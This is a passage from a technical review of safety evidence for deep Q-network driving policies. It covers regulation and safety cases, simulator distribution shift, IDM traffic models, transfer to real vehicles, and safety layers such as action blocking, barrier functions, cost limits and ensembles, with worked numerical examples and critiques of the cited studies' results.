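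To show that a system meets this standard, a manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also have an audited process for managing safety and monitor its cars after release. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, but UN News (2026) reports that their virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A D3QN study in highway-env or SUMO would therefore need to show separately that the simulator resembles the road.

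A parallel UN Global Technical Regulation combines virtual, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation does not rely on explicit performance figures and applies only through each country's own rule-making. The UN rules do not cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they exclude lane-keeping or braking aids that a driver supervises.

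Three technical standards give more detail about the evidence, and manufacturers follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it:

- **ISO 21448** (2022) deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. A Q-network that misjudges a gap is an example. Developers have to identify situations that trigger such errors, search for unknown ones, and justify the risk that remains.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data, testing and monitoring in use.
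- **UL 4600**, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It also asks for measurements in service that would reveal a false assumption in the argument.

None of the three specifies a number of miles or a collision rate sufficient for approval. A D3QN's developer would have to propose an acceptable collision rate, justify it, and show that the tests could have detected a higher one.

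## Do the results hold outside the training conditions?

A collision rate measured in a simulator applies to that simulator's roads, drivers, sensors and vehicle. A change in any of these after training is a *distribution shift*. Training has usually stopped by then, so no new rewards correct the Q-values, and the network keeps giving high values to actions that used to work.

Take again the car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped vehicle. It needs 40 metres to stop and chooses an action every 4 metres, so carrying on for one more step is safe at any gap of 44 metres or more. Four kinds of change can make the car's choices wrong:

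| What changes | During training | After training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road or traffic | The car detects stopped vehicles from 80 metres away | A bend hides them until 35 metres | Driving at 20 m/s still has the highest Q-value, but the car cannot stop in time |
| Other drivers | Cars in the next lane brake at once if the car swerves in front of them | A driver reacts a second late | The swerve causes a crash |
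| Sensor data | The network receives the exact gap | The sensor reports 45 metres when the gap is 42 | The car carries on and has only 38 metres left to stop |
| Vehicle | The car brakes at 5 m/s² | A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², so stopping takes 50 metres | At 45 metres the car carries on, although it is already too late to stop |

The Q-values in all four cases could be exactly right for the training conditions, so more tests in the same simulator would keep giving good scores.

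### Simulated drivers that brake for the car

Many of the highway and junction studies surround the car with vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), often with MOBIL for lane changes. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, explain both models, which they helped to develop. IDM sets a vehicle's acceleration with this formula:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

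where v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and a the maximum acceleration. The desired gap s* is

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here s₀ is the gap at a standstill, T is the driver's preferred time gap, Δv is the closing speed and b is a comfortable braking rate. For a normal driver, Kesting and colleagues suggest a desired speed of 120 km/h, with T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1.4 m/s² and b = 2 m/s².

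Suppose the ego vehicle, at 20 m/s, moves into a lane 12 metres ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. The desired gap is then about 137 metres, and the formula makes the car behind brake at 181 m/s², more than 20 times what real brakes can do. Even if the simulator limits braking to 8 m/s², the car behind matches the ego vehicle's speed after closing 6 of the 12 metres, because the formula has no reaction time. A human driver who took one second to react would close 10 metres before braking and then hit the ego vehicle.

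In the simulation, the network receives no penalty for this lane change and may gain speed or a better lane from it. The network can therefore learn a high Q-value for a manoeuvre that is safe only because the simulated driver behind reacts instantly.

Under MOBIL, a simulated driver changes lane only if the change passes two tests. The new follower must not have to brake harder than about 4 m/s², and the change must improve the combined acceleration of the driver and the affected neighbours, whose share researchers can weight. For example, *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used weights of 1 for vehicles to the side and 0.5 for the vehicle behind, and required a gain of at least 0.1 m/s². Kesting and colleagues point out that the braking test rules out crashes from lane changes as long as the car-following model is itself free of crashes. But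 the test restricts only the simulated drivers, so a Q-network that controls the ego vehicle can still cut in.

Researchers can vary the traffic by changing the driver settings. Kesting and colleagues' aggressive driver has a desired speed of 140 km/h and a time gap of 1 second, while their timid driver has a desired speed of 100 km/h and a time gap of 1.8 seconds. Both drivers follow the same formula and brake without delay, so a test with aggressive drivers has smaller gaps but no inattention. Kesting and colleagues state that collisions in such traffic models have no explanatory or predictive power, and that modelling safety would require a realistic account of how drivers perceive and react.

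SUMO has a setting for imperfect driving, σ, which Makantasis and colleagues varied in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019). With σ at zero, their car crashed in 2 of 100 drives in each of two traffic conditions. With σ at 0.5, it crashed in 3 of 100 drives in one condition and 4 of 100 in the other. Differences of one or two crashes could easily be due to chance.

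### Traffic based on recordings

An alternative is to replay recorded human traffic, but recorded drivers can't react to a car that wasn't in the original traffic. In Yildirim and colleagues' work, recorded vehicles drove into their car from behind. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) used a compromise in which vehicles followed their recordings until the braking that IDM calculated was needed to avoid hitting the ego vehicle exceeded 2 m/s², and then switched to IDM. This prevents unfair rear-end crashes but reintroduces drivers who react instantly.

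nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving data, offers both replayed traffic and IDM vehicles. Its pedestrians and cyclists do not react in either mode, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024).

IDM imitates human driving poorly even when it is safe. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recreated four road scenes from NGSIM, a collection of recorded traffic. Cars driven by IDM never crashed, but their paths scored only 0.03 to 0.06 for similarity to the recorded human paths, where 1 is a perfect match. Fitting IDM's settings to the data did not improve the match.

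Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced nuPlan's IDM vehicles with drivers learned from data. They ran 8-second simulations in which the same planner always drove the ego vehicle:

| Other vehicles | Variety of their paths | Collisions with each other | Collisions with the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 0.988 | 0.40% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 0.841 | 0.17% | 2.33% |
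| Learned drivers | 0.987 | 0.44% | 1.45% |

IDM vehicles hit each other least often but hit the ego vehicle most often. Peng, Yao and colleagues attribute this to IDM responding only to the vehicle directly ahead. So IDM does not always make a test easier. An IDM vehicle can avoid hitting a car that cuts in ahead of it, but it does not respond to one that approaches from the side.

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) made a similar replacement and found that tests with IDM traffic had overstated how well planners drive. The planners' scores fell by different amounts, which changed their ranking. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that the scoring explains part of this drop. Some of nuPlan's rules reward a car for staying close to what the recorded human did, so they penalise a car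 that drives well but differently. Reactive traffic makes the human's path harder to follow. Counting collisions would avoid this problem.

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) made the same replacement for Q-networks, putting driver models learned from German motorway recordings into highway-env and training DQNs among them. Its title indicates that a more human-like driver model is not necessarily more useful for training. A simple test for an existing D3QN would be to train it among IDM vehicles and then count its crashes among learned driver models.

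### Moving a network to another junction

Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura (2017), in *Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections*, measured what happens when the road changes and the rest of the simulation stays the same. Their DQN decided when a car waiting at a junction should go. They trained one network for each of five tasks in SUMO, then tested every network on all five without further training. The other cars followed IDM. These are the collision rates:

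| Tested on | Trained on right turn | Trained on left turn | Trained on left turn across two lanes | Trained on going straight | Trained on six-lane crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 1.0% | 1.5% | 18.8% | 1.8% | 25.8% |
| Left turn | 12.3% | 3.7% | 23.1% | 4.8% | 33.7% |
| Left turn across two lanes | 29.8% | 23.6% | 8.2% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Going straight | 12.7% | 2.7% | 21.0% | 2.3% | 30.0% |
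| Six-lane crossing | 41.2% | 39.2% | 27.6% | 37.4% | 21.4% |

On every task, the network trained for that task had the lowest collision rate. The networks for turning left and going straight could replace each other with little loss in performance, but most other swaps raised the collision rate sharply.

Training on a hard junction did not prepare a network for easy ones. The six-lane network crashed in about a quarter of right turns, while the network trained on right turns crashed in 1%. The six-lane network's successful right turns took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 for the other network, so it was probably setting off too early.

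The reward also penalized crashes lightly, deducting 1 point for a collision and the same total for waiting the full 20 seconds (0.01 points for each of 100 steps). A better reward might have lowered all the rates in the table, including those for networks tested on the task they were trained on.

The other cars may also have prevented some crashes. They braked for about 2.8 seconds on average during the six-lane crossing, compared with about 0.4 seconds during a right turn. They probably braked for each other some of that time, but human drivers who reacted more slowly would have had less time to avoid a car that pulled out.

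Further training on the new junction usually helped. A network with 10,000 training iterations on one task almost always performed better than an untrained network at the start of the next task, and sometimes at the end as well. But the further training made it worse at the first task. When Isele and colleagues trained one network on all five tasks in turn, it lost much of what it had learned earlier. A developer who retrains a network on a new hazard therefore has to repeat the old tests too.

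In *Driving Tasks Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether a dueling DQN could transfer what it learned between turning left, turning right and going straight. They conclude that policies transfer between similar tasks, and that the dueling network transfers better than plain DQN. But they tested for only 10 episodes, too few to rule out frequent crashes. Their simulated drivers could also predict one another's positions three seconds ahead, which makes the surrounding traffic unusually orderly.

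Other transfer tests do not count crashes. Sözen (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Exploration Algorithms in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested DQNs on two unfamiliar CARLA maps but, like Sozuduz, measured only reward.

### From simulated to recorded sensor data

In *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*, Isele and Cosgun (2017) also trained their junction DQN on recorded real traffic. They parked an automated car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, and recorded passing traffic with six laser scanners, while a person in the car marked when a left turn would have been safe. They used about one minute of this recording for training, in which around 20 cars passed. If the network selected "go", the person's label determined whether the attempt counted as a success or a collision.

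A network pretrained in simulation reached 90% success on that recording in about half as many iterations as one without pretraining. On a second recording from the same junction, success levelled off at about 80%. Isele and Cosgun attribute the drop to overfitting: the network had learned details of the first one-minute recording that did not apply to the second.

The simulation therefore saved training time, but one wrong or missing decision in five is far too many for a real left turn. The network never moved the car, so the test also left out how approaching drivers would have reacted. The retrained network had adapted so closely to the recording that when Isele and Cosgun put it back into the simulated left turn, it consistently waited until time ran out.

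### Sensor errors and deliberate searches for failure

Most of the driving studies with low collision rates gave their networks exact positions and speeds from the simulator. Isele and colleagues also assumed that every car was always visible, so their collision rates don't include crashes caused by a blocked view, such as when a parked van hides another car. In the crosswalk study, Trumpp and colleagues added perception errors to the pedestrian but not to the car.

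Random noise and deliberate disturbance test different things. In the braking example, the car wrongly carries on at a true gap of 42 metres if its sensor reports 44 or more. Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre cause this in about 2% of readings, but an adversary who can add 2 metres to the reading can cause it every time. Searching for the worst disturbance is therefore a fast way to find a weakness, but the resulting failure rate does not measure how often the car would fail on a road.

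Noise can harmlessly reverse the choice between two equally good steering angles by changing which one has the higher Q-value. It would be useful to search for small disturbances that make the car choose an action much worse than the best one, and to check the result by simulating what happens next.

Testers can also disturb the traffic. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) used language models to rewrite recorded traffic scenes, for example by adding a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car, and tested a conventional planner on 50 of the rewritten scenes. Such scenes would also be suitable for testing a D3QN, provided that the car can still avoid a crash, since an adversary with no limits can always cause one.

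Retraining on the failures may help, but there is little evidence for it. *Simulation and Learning for Urban Mobility* (2019), a dissertation about a different kind of driving network, shows a car colliding with an adversary vehicle and then avoiding it after additional training. This is a single example, and the dissertation gives no failure rate before or after the retraining. A convincing test would count failures on both old and new attacks and repeat the ordinary drives, because the junction networks forgot earlier tasks when they learned new ones.

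### Q-networks on physical vehicles

Lambert, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ASV Navigation Through Ground to Water Cross-Domain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report one of the longest physical tests of a Q-network. They trained a plain DQN to steer a simulated ground robot around obstacles, then used it unchanged on a real ground robot and a real boat.

Lambert and colleagues' network chose among five changes of heading, from 80 degrees left to 80 degrees right. A conventional controller turned each choice into motor commands, so the network did not have to learn how a particular vehicle moves. They also scaled all the inputs to between 0 and 1, which let them extend the laser scanner's range from 3 to 15 metres for a simulated boat without retraining the network. They did have to adjust the conventional controller for the boat, which took about two hours.

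The real robot avoided four cardboard boxes on a 120-metre course. The boat avoided anchored buoys on a lake over 52 minutes and more than 3.5 km. This supports Ronecker and Zhu's argument that a choice of target should transfer to a real vehicle more easily than a steering command.

But the boat's task was much easier than driving. The boat moved at about 1.1 m/s, and the obstacles stayed in place apart from one passing boat. While avoiding the buoys, it was on average about 5 metres or more from its planned line, which is more than the width of a traffic lane. By the rule of three, 3.5 km without a collision is still consistent with a rate as high as one collision every 1.2 km.

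Xie and colleagues' robot, at up to 1.4 km/h, provides similar evidence for a D3QN. Tests with moving cars on a small scale have used other methods. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO policies in a simulated car race and transferred them without retraining to a one-tenth-scale car. Another car then approached it at a model junction, 10 times from each direction. The baseline was a conventional planner that repeatedly calculates the best path. These are the shares of collisions avoided:

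| Method | Car from the right | Car head-on | Car from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| PPO, trained to overtake race cars | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| PPO, trained against oncoming race cars | 80% | 60% | 70% |

In approaches from the sides, each PPO policy succeeded in only one more trial than the planner. The second policy's lead in head-on approaches is more convincing, at six successful trials to one, but the policy still crashed in four of 10 trials at 1 m/s.

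Sivashangaran and colleagues also added a penalty for switching instantly from full left to full right steering, which was possible only in simulation. A policy that exploits this weaves from side to side on real hardware. A Q-network with a fixed list of steering angles could learn the same behavior.

### The staged route to a full-size car

A developer does not have to go straight from a simulator to a public road. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology*, propose four stages that replace simulated parts with real ones. They developed a double DQN that brakes for pedestrians to try out the route:

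| Stage | What is real | Result for the double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing; software simulates the car and the street | Stopped for two pedestrians from 15 m/s |
| Hardware in the loop | The car's control computer and its data links | Stopped before the crosswalk from 15 m/s |
| Vehicle in virtual environment | A full-size car in an empty test area | None; a person drove the car |
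| Public road | Everything | None |

In the third stage, satellite positioning tracks the real car, and a virtual copy makes the same movements in CARLA. The simulator sends the virtual car's sensor data back to the real one, which can then brake for a simulated pedestrian. A real pedestrian can take part from a separate area by carrying a phone that reports their movements. This setup exposes a policy to real brakes, tyres and delays without endangering anyone. It does not test real cameras or laser scanners, because the sensor data are simulated.

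In the first two stages, Chen and colleagues demonstrate the double DQN but do not measure its safety. They show one street scene at one starting speed and give no collision rate. Their vehicle model can also become inaccurate when the speed is exactly zero, which matters because they are testing whether the vehicle stops. In the results section, they present the double DQN's braking in the hardware test, but in the conclusion they describe that test as one of conventional path-following and add that the full test of collision avoidance is still in progress.

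*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) also tested an actor-critic method with hardware, connecting a policy based on SAC to a physical steering system while software simulated the car, its tyres and the traffic. A motor turned the steering wheel, and the simulator used the angle the wheel actually reached. This tests whether the policy can cope with imperfect steering, which matters more for a swerve than for braking. According to the paper, the test does not fully replace experiments with a real vehicle.

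None of the driving studies discussed so far tested a double or dueling Q-network in a full-size car on a public road. The next step for Chen and colleagues' double DQN would be to let it brake the real car in the empty test area, over many runs with different speeds, road surfaces and pedestrian movements.

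## How much does a separate safety check add?

Several research groups place a *safety layer* between the Q-network and the car, which checks each action the network chooses and can block or correct it before it causes harm. Other designs build caution into training or compare several networks. These additions often remove many or all of the collisions in simulation. But each relies on assumptions about other drivers, sensors and brakes, and the tests rarely show how much the learned network still contributes to safety.

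One situation can illustrate five designs. The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, 15 metres behind a van at the same speed. A car in the left lane is 10 metres behind the ego vehicle and travelling at 25 m/s. Every vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², and every driver, human or automated, needs half a second to react. The Q-network outputs 12 for changing left, 10 for carrying on and 7 for braking, so it would select the lane change. If the car behind did not brake, it would hit the ego vehicle about 2 seconds later.

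### Blocking unsafe actions

The simplest layer tests the actions in order of their Q-values and executes the first one that passes. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use this method as a baseline and credit it to a 2018 study by Mirchevska and colleagues. The usual test is a safe distance, the gap that a following vehicle needs in order to stop behind one that brakes as hard as it can:

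d = vδ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v is the follower's speed, δ its reaction time and b its braking rate, while u and c are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle in front. (Yan and colleagues use a longer version that also covers collisions before both vehicles have stopped.)

If the ego vehicle moved left, the faster car would need a gap of 31 metres but have only 10, so the layer blocks the lane change. The action with the next-highest Q-value is carrying on. Behind the van, the two braking distances cancel out, so the ego vehicle needs only the 10 metres it covers while reacting. It has 15, so it carries on.

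An action that passes the test must also leave the car with a safe action at every later step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, addresses this with a layer that checks lane changes and junction crossings before the car starts them. The layer restricts the car to situations where braking can keep it safe indefinitely.

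### Looking half a second ahead

A look-ahead check predicts where road users will be and blocks actions expected to cause a collision. Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, added one to a double DQN that controls a car turning left through crowds of pedestrians. One learned model estimates the current situation from noisy observations, and another predicts the pedestrians' paths. If the check predicts that the chosen action would lead to a collision within half a second, the car brakes fully instead.

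In 200 test drives per system, the collision rate fell from 6% (12 crashes) without the safety check to 0% with it. This difference is too large to attribute to chance in the test drives. By the rule of three, the true rate with the check could still be as high as 1.5%.

A safety check that looks half a second ahead suits slow cars. In the example with the van, it would allow the dangerous lane change, because the faster car closes only 2.5 metres of the 10-metre gap in that time. At 20 m/s, a car that starts braking half a second before hitting a stationary obstacle has 10 metres left but needs 33 to stop, assuming it brakes at 6 m/s². With the same braking, it can stop in time only from 6 m/s (22 km/h) or less.

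### Correcting the command with a barrier function

A *control barrier function* adjusts a command by the smallest amount that keeps the car safe. It assigns each situation a number h, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller then requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, the car may approach it quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at zero the car may not get any closer.

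Suppose the network chooses an acceleration of 2 m/s² towards the van. A simple choice for h is the gap minus the distance covered in half a second, which is 15 − 10 = 5 metres. With α = 0.1 per second, h may fall by at most 0.5 metres per second. Each 1 m/s² of acceleration makes h fall by 0.5 metres per second, so the controller cuts the acceleration from 2 to 1 m/s². A similar function for the faster car would limit how far the ego vehicle can steer left.

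*Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Developing and Evaluating VRU Safety* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a controller working under a double DQN. It is the final report of a project funded by the US Department of Transportation and comes from the Ohio State University group behind the staged double DQN tests. The double DQN decides five times a second whether to stay in lane, move left or move right. A hundred times a second, the controller looks for a steering angle that takes the car toward its target and keeps it out of a circular danger zone around each obstacle. If it can't do both, the formula allows the car to miss the target but not to enter a danger zone. Each calculation takes less than a millisecond.

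In the most useful demonstration, the planner wrongly directs the car to merge into a lane occupied by a cyclist. A controller that only follows the planned path hits the cyclist, while the one with the barrier function steers around them. This is direct evidence that a safety layer can correct a bad decision, but only in one scene at 5 m/s. The project reports no collision rates.

The mathematics also provides less protection than the word "barrier" suggests. In the more realistic vehicle model, speed is constant, so the controller can steer but not brake. The printed formula contains the cyclist's position but not velocity, so it treats a moving cyclist as stationary at each instant. If the car points exactly at the centre of an obstacle, the term that multiplies the steering angle is zero, so steering cannot make an unsafe command safe. In the simpler vehicle model, Chen and colleagues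 calculate the safe command without limits on speed or turning, then reduce it to a feasible value that may no longer be safe.

### Learning under a cost limit

A *Lagrangian* DQN has no separate check while driving. It learns the expected reward of each action and its expected collision cost, then picks the action with the highest value of reward − λ × cost. The multiplier λ works like a collision penalty, except that the program sets it during training:

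λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

where η is a small step size. If the car crashes more often than the limit allows, λ rises. For the car behind the van, the values might be:

| | Change left | Carry on | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Crash risk | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Score at λ = 20 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Score at λ = 100 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Early in training, with λ at 20, the car changes lanes. After enough crashes have pushed λ to 100, it carries on.

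The limit applies to an average. If the designer allows one crash per 1,000 drives, the car could crash every time it meets a junction that turns up once in 1,000 drives and still stay within the limit. Yan and colleagues also note that such methods can violate their constraints early in training and when conditions change.

### Falling back when networks disagree

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on overlapping data. Their outputs should be similar in familiar situations and differ more in unfamiliar ones. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained ten dueling networks with the double DQN target to drive a lorry on a simulated highway. For each action, they divided the spread of the ten Q-values by their mean and rejected the action if the result was above 0.02. If every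 action was rejected, the lorry stayed in its lane and braked at 4 m/s².

If the ten networks gave a left lane change a value of 12 with a spread of 0.6, the ratio would be 0.05 and the layer would reject it. Carrying on, with a value of 10 and a spread of 0.1, would have a ratio of 0.01 and pass. But a car approaching at 25 m/s is ordinary traffic, so all ten networks might well give the lane change a value close to 12 and be wrong.

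Hoel and colleagues tested situations that were missing from training. In one, a vehicle stood still on the highway and slower traffic blocked the next lane. With only one double DQN, the lorry braked too late and crashed. With the ensemble, uncertainty rose above the threshold as soon as the vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the lorry stopped with room to spare. In another, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s, when the maximum in training was 35 m/s. The lorry pulled out in front of the car when controlled by the single network, but waited when controlled by the ensemble. The margin was narrow, with an uncertainty of just over 0.025 for the lane change and about 0.015 for staying in lane and braking gently.

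The ratio also depends on how the designers write the reward. If episodes never end, adding one point to the reward at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, would raise every Q-value by 100 without changing which action is best. A mean of 100 would become 200, so the same disagreement would produce half the ratio, and unfamiliar actions might pass the check.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* that, at junctions, the fallback removed all collisions in familiar traffic and most in unfamiliar traffic. Part of the benefit may come from harder braking, because the fallback could brake at up to 10 m/s², twice the limit on the network's own actions.

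Disagreement between networks reveals a lack of experience, but it doesn't measure danger. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), a follow-up study, shows this at a junction where buildings hide the crossing traffic. A double DQN learned to drive through at full speed because crossing traffic was rare and the risk gave a higher reward on average. It crashed in 10.7% of tests. More networks trained on the same reward could all choose the same risky action. A network trained to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes slowed down and crashed in 0.1% of tests.

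### When another driver brakes harder than assumed

None of the five designs guarantees that the car will never crash:

| Design | What it guarantees | Other drivers | Sensing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action blocking | A large enough gap to stop | Brake no harder than assumed and stay in lane | Exact gaps and speeds | Brakes as hard and as soon as assumed |
| Look-ahead | No collision within the predicted period | Follow the predicted paths | Accurate enough for the prediction | Moves as predicted |
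| Barrier function | The car stays out of the danger zone | Move as the formula assumes | Exact positions | Can carry out the corrected command |
| Cost limit | An average cost below the limit, if training succeeds | Behave as in training | As in training | As in training |
| Ensemble fallback | Nothing formal | Leave room for the fallback to work | Reveals the hazard early enough | Can stop in the space left |

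Hoel and colleagues say themselves, in the highway study, that a formal guarantee would probably need a separate safety layer underneath the ensemble.

Now suppose the van brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the assumed 6. It stops after 25 metres. The ego vehicle covers 10 metres before it reacts and another 33 while braking, so it needed a gap of about 18 metres. The safety layer, working as designed, had allowed a gap of only 15, so the ego vehicle hits the stationary van at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

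The barrier function fails for the same reason. After half a second, the van has slowed to 16 m/s and h has fallen to 4. The formula then requires braking of at least 7.2 m/s², more than the ego vehicle's brakes can deliver.

A more cautious designer could assume that the van brakes at 8 m/s² and keep a gap of 18 metres. If the van hits something and stops at once, the car needs 43 metres. A wet road also increases the safe gap, from 10 metres to about 17 if the car can brake at only 5 m/s² while the van still manages 6 m/s². A guarantee therefore requires either large gaps, which other cars will fill, or an assumption about braking that some vehicle will eventually violate.

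### The 2026 highway study

Yan and colleagues (June 2026) test the widest range of these methods on the same roads. The cars drive for up to 40 seconds in CARLA on a two-lane highway, an entry ramp and an exit ramp. In a harder version of each scene, vehicles in the next lane may suddenly move across when the ego vehicle is close. The probability of this is 1 in 9 for an aggressive driver and 1 in 27 for a cautious one.

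Their own method combines three components. One is a *reward machine*, a small set of rules that tracks the stage of a task and sets the reward accordingly. Its four states cover keeping lane and changing lane, each with safe or unsafe gaps. The car earns points for speed while the gaps are safe and nothing otherwise, but the reward machine does not block any action.

The method blocks actions by using a group of up to 11 DQNs. The first network chooses among four actions: speed up, keep the same speed, slow down or change lane. If the layer rejects the choice, a second network trained without that action chooses among the other three. If the layer also rejects that choice, a third network chooses between the remaining two. In the example with the van, the first network would choose the lane change and the second would choose a speed.

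The third component, called mapping, adapts the rules to different road layouts. It also makes the distance check treat a vehicle near the lane marking as a hazard in both lanes.

These are the shares of drives without a collision, in training and then in tests:

| Scene | Plain DQN | Lagrangian DQN | Rule-based takeover | Action checking | Action checking with mapping | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
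| Two lanes | 0% / 8.6% | 89.5% / 96.9% | 91.4% / 89.1% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Merging | 0% / 97.3% | 84.6% / 57.1% | 94.2% / 48.2% | 99.8% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Exiting | 0% / 62.1% | 18.6% / 40.0% | 81.9% / 97.8% | 99.6% / 99.7% | 99.4% / 99.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 0% / 5.0% | 79.2% / 37.9% | 46.9% / 78.1% | 75.5% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 87.5% | 100% / 92.9% |
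| Merging, forced lane changes | 4.7% / 62.0% | 5.7% / 48.7% | 0% / 85.3% | 36.4% / 89.7% | 93.8% / 88.5% | 100% / 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 0% / 27.5% | 43.1% / 64.2% | 91.8% / 75.1% | 19.9% / 66.6% | 83.4% / 85.8% | 100% / 92.7% |

In the takeover method, IDM overrides the network's unsafe actions. Yan and colleagues also tested a DQN with a reward machine but without blocking unsafe actions. They plot its results but don't give the rates as numbers. They report that it did better than a plain DQN but was still sensitive to traffic density.

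In ordinary traffic, simple action checking did almost as well as the combined method. But with forced lane changes by other vehicles on the two-lane road, its collision-free rate fell from 100% to 38.0%, because the safe-distance rule assumes that vehicles in the next lane stay there. Adding the mapping raised the rate to 87.5%, so a better description of the hazard helped more than anything else Yan and colleagues added to the check.

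Their ablation on the same road supports the same conclusion. Removing the mapping from the combined method lowered its rate from 92.9% to 37.7%, and removing the group of networks, which includes the blocking, lowered it to 38.8%. Without the reward machine, the rate was still 87.1%, almost the same as the 87.5% for action checking with mapping, which needs only one network. The extra networks therefore seem to add little safety beyond taking the next-best Q-value.

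Yan and colleagues report that their method crashed in 4.6% to 7.3% of tests in the harder scenes, and in 13.4% of tests on a three-lane road with forced lane changes. Their conclusion that the method maintains collision-free behaviour in both training and deployment therefore does not hold for these scenes.

Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Plain DQN crashed in every training drive on the entry ramp, yet had no collision in 97.3% of tests there. It also crashed in over 90% of two-lane tests, far more often than most highway DQNs in other studies, and such a weak baseline makes any safety method look good. With forced lane changes, the combined method had no collisions in training but did crash in tests.

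The conditions were also easy for a highway. The ego vehicle could not exceed 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the layer received exact positions and speeds from the simulator. The layer's table of safe actions always contains at least one entry. If the vehicles ahead and behind are both too close and changing lanes is unsafe, the table lists "same speed" as safe, which may be the least bad choice but is not guaranteed to be safe.

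### A language model as collision predictor

*SARAD*, a study from May 2026, replaces the distance formula with a learned prediction. During training, a large language model suggests actions in place of a DQN's usual random exploration. A smaller language model with 0.6 billion parameters predicts whether each suggestion will lead to a collision. If it predicts one, fixed rules such as emergency braking or staying in lane take over. The small model learned from 20,000 examples taken just before collisions and 20,000 safe ones.

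The results come from highway-env and do not include a collision rate. Over the later part of training, average episode length rose from 23.3 seconds with plain DQN to 24.9 seconds with the full system. With a conventional statistical predictor in place of the language model, it reached 24.4 seconds, so the language model itself added at most about half a second. Each learning curve shows a single training run, and a difference that small could easily come from the choice of seed.

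The episode lengths also suggest that many drives still ended in a crash. A drive ends after 40 seconds or at a collision, so if the lengths are in seconds, an average of 24.9 means that at least 38% of these drives ended in a crash, even with the predictor. For plain DQN, the minimum is 42%.

The predictor may not protect the finished network, because its stated purpose is to screen the language model's suggestions, which the program uses less and less as training progresses. *SARAD* is therefore better evidence about safer exploration than about a safety layer for a car on the road.

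### The "absolutely safe" lane change

In *Lane-changing Decision-making using Single-step Deep Q Network* (2020), Song, Huang and Zhong make a much stronger claim, describing their trained system as "absolutely safe". They use a network to judge whether a lane change is feasible. Its single output is the expected reward of changing lane now, and the car changes lane if that number is above zero.

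The reward is 1 for a successful lane change and −5 for a collision. If the crash risk is p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − 5p, which is positive whenever p is below one in six. A perfectly trained network would therefore make a lane change with a 16% chance of a crash. The reward allows this even if such cases were rare in the training traffic.

The evidence comes from training, where no collisions occurred in the last 4,300 of 6,000 episodes. There was no separate test. If every one of those episodes had been an independent trial of the final network, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the collision rate at 0.07%, or about one crash in 1,400 lane changes. Song and colleagues point out that the target lane may well be empty when the car makes its decision, which means many episodes tested nothing difficult.

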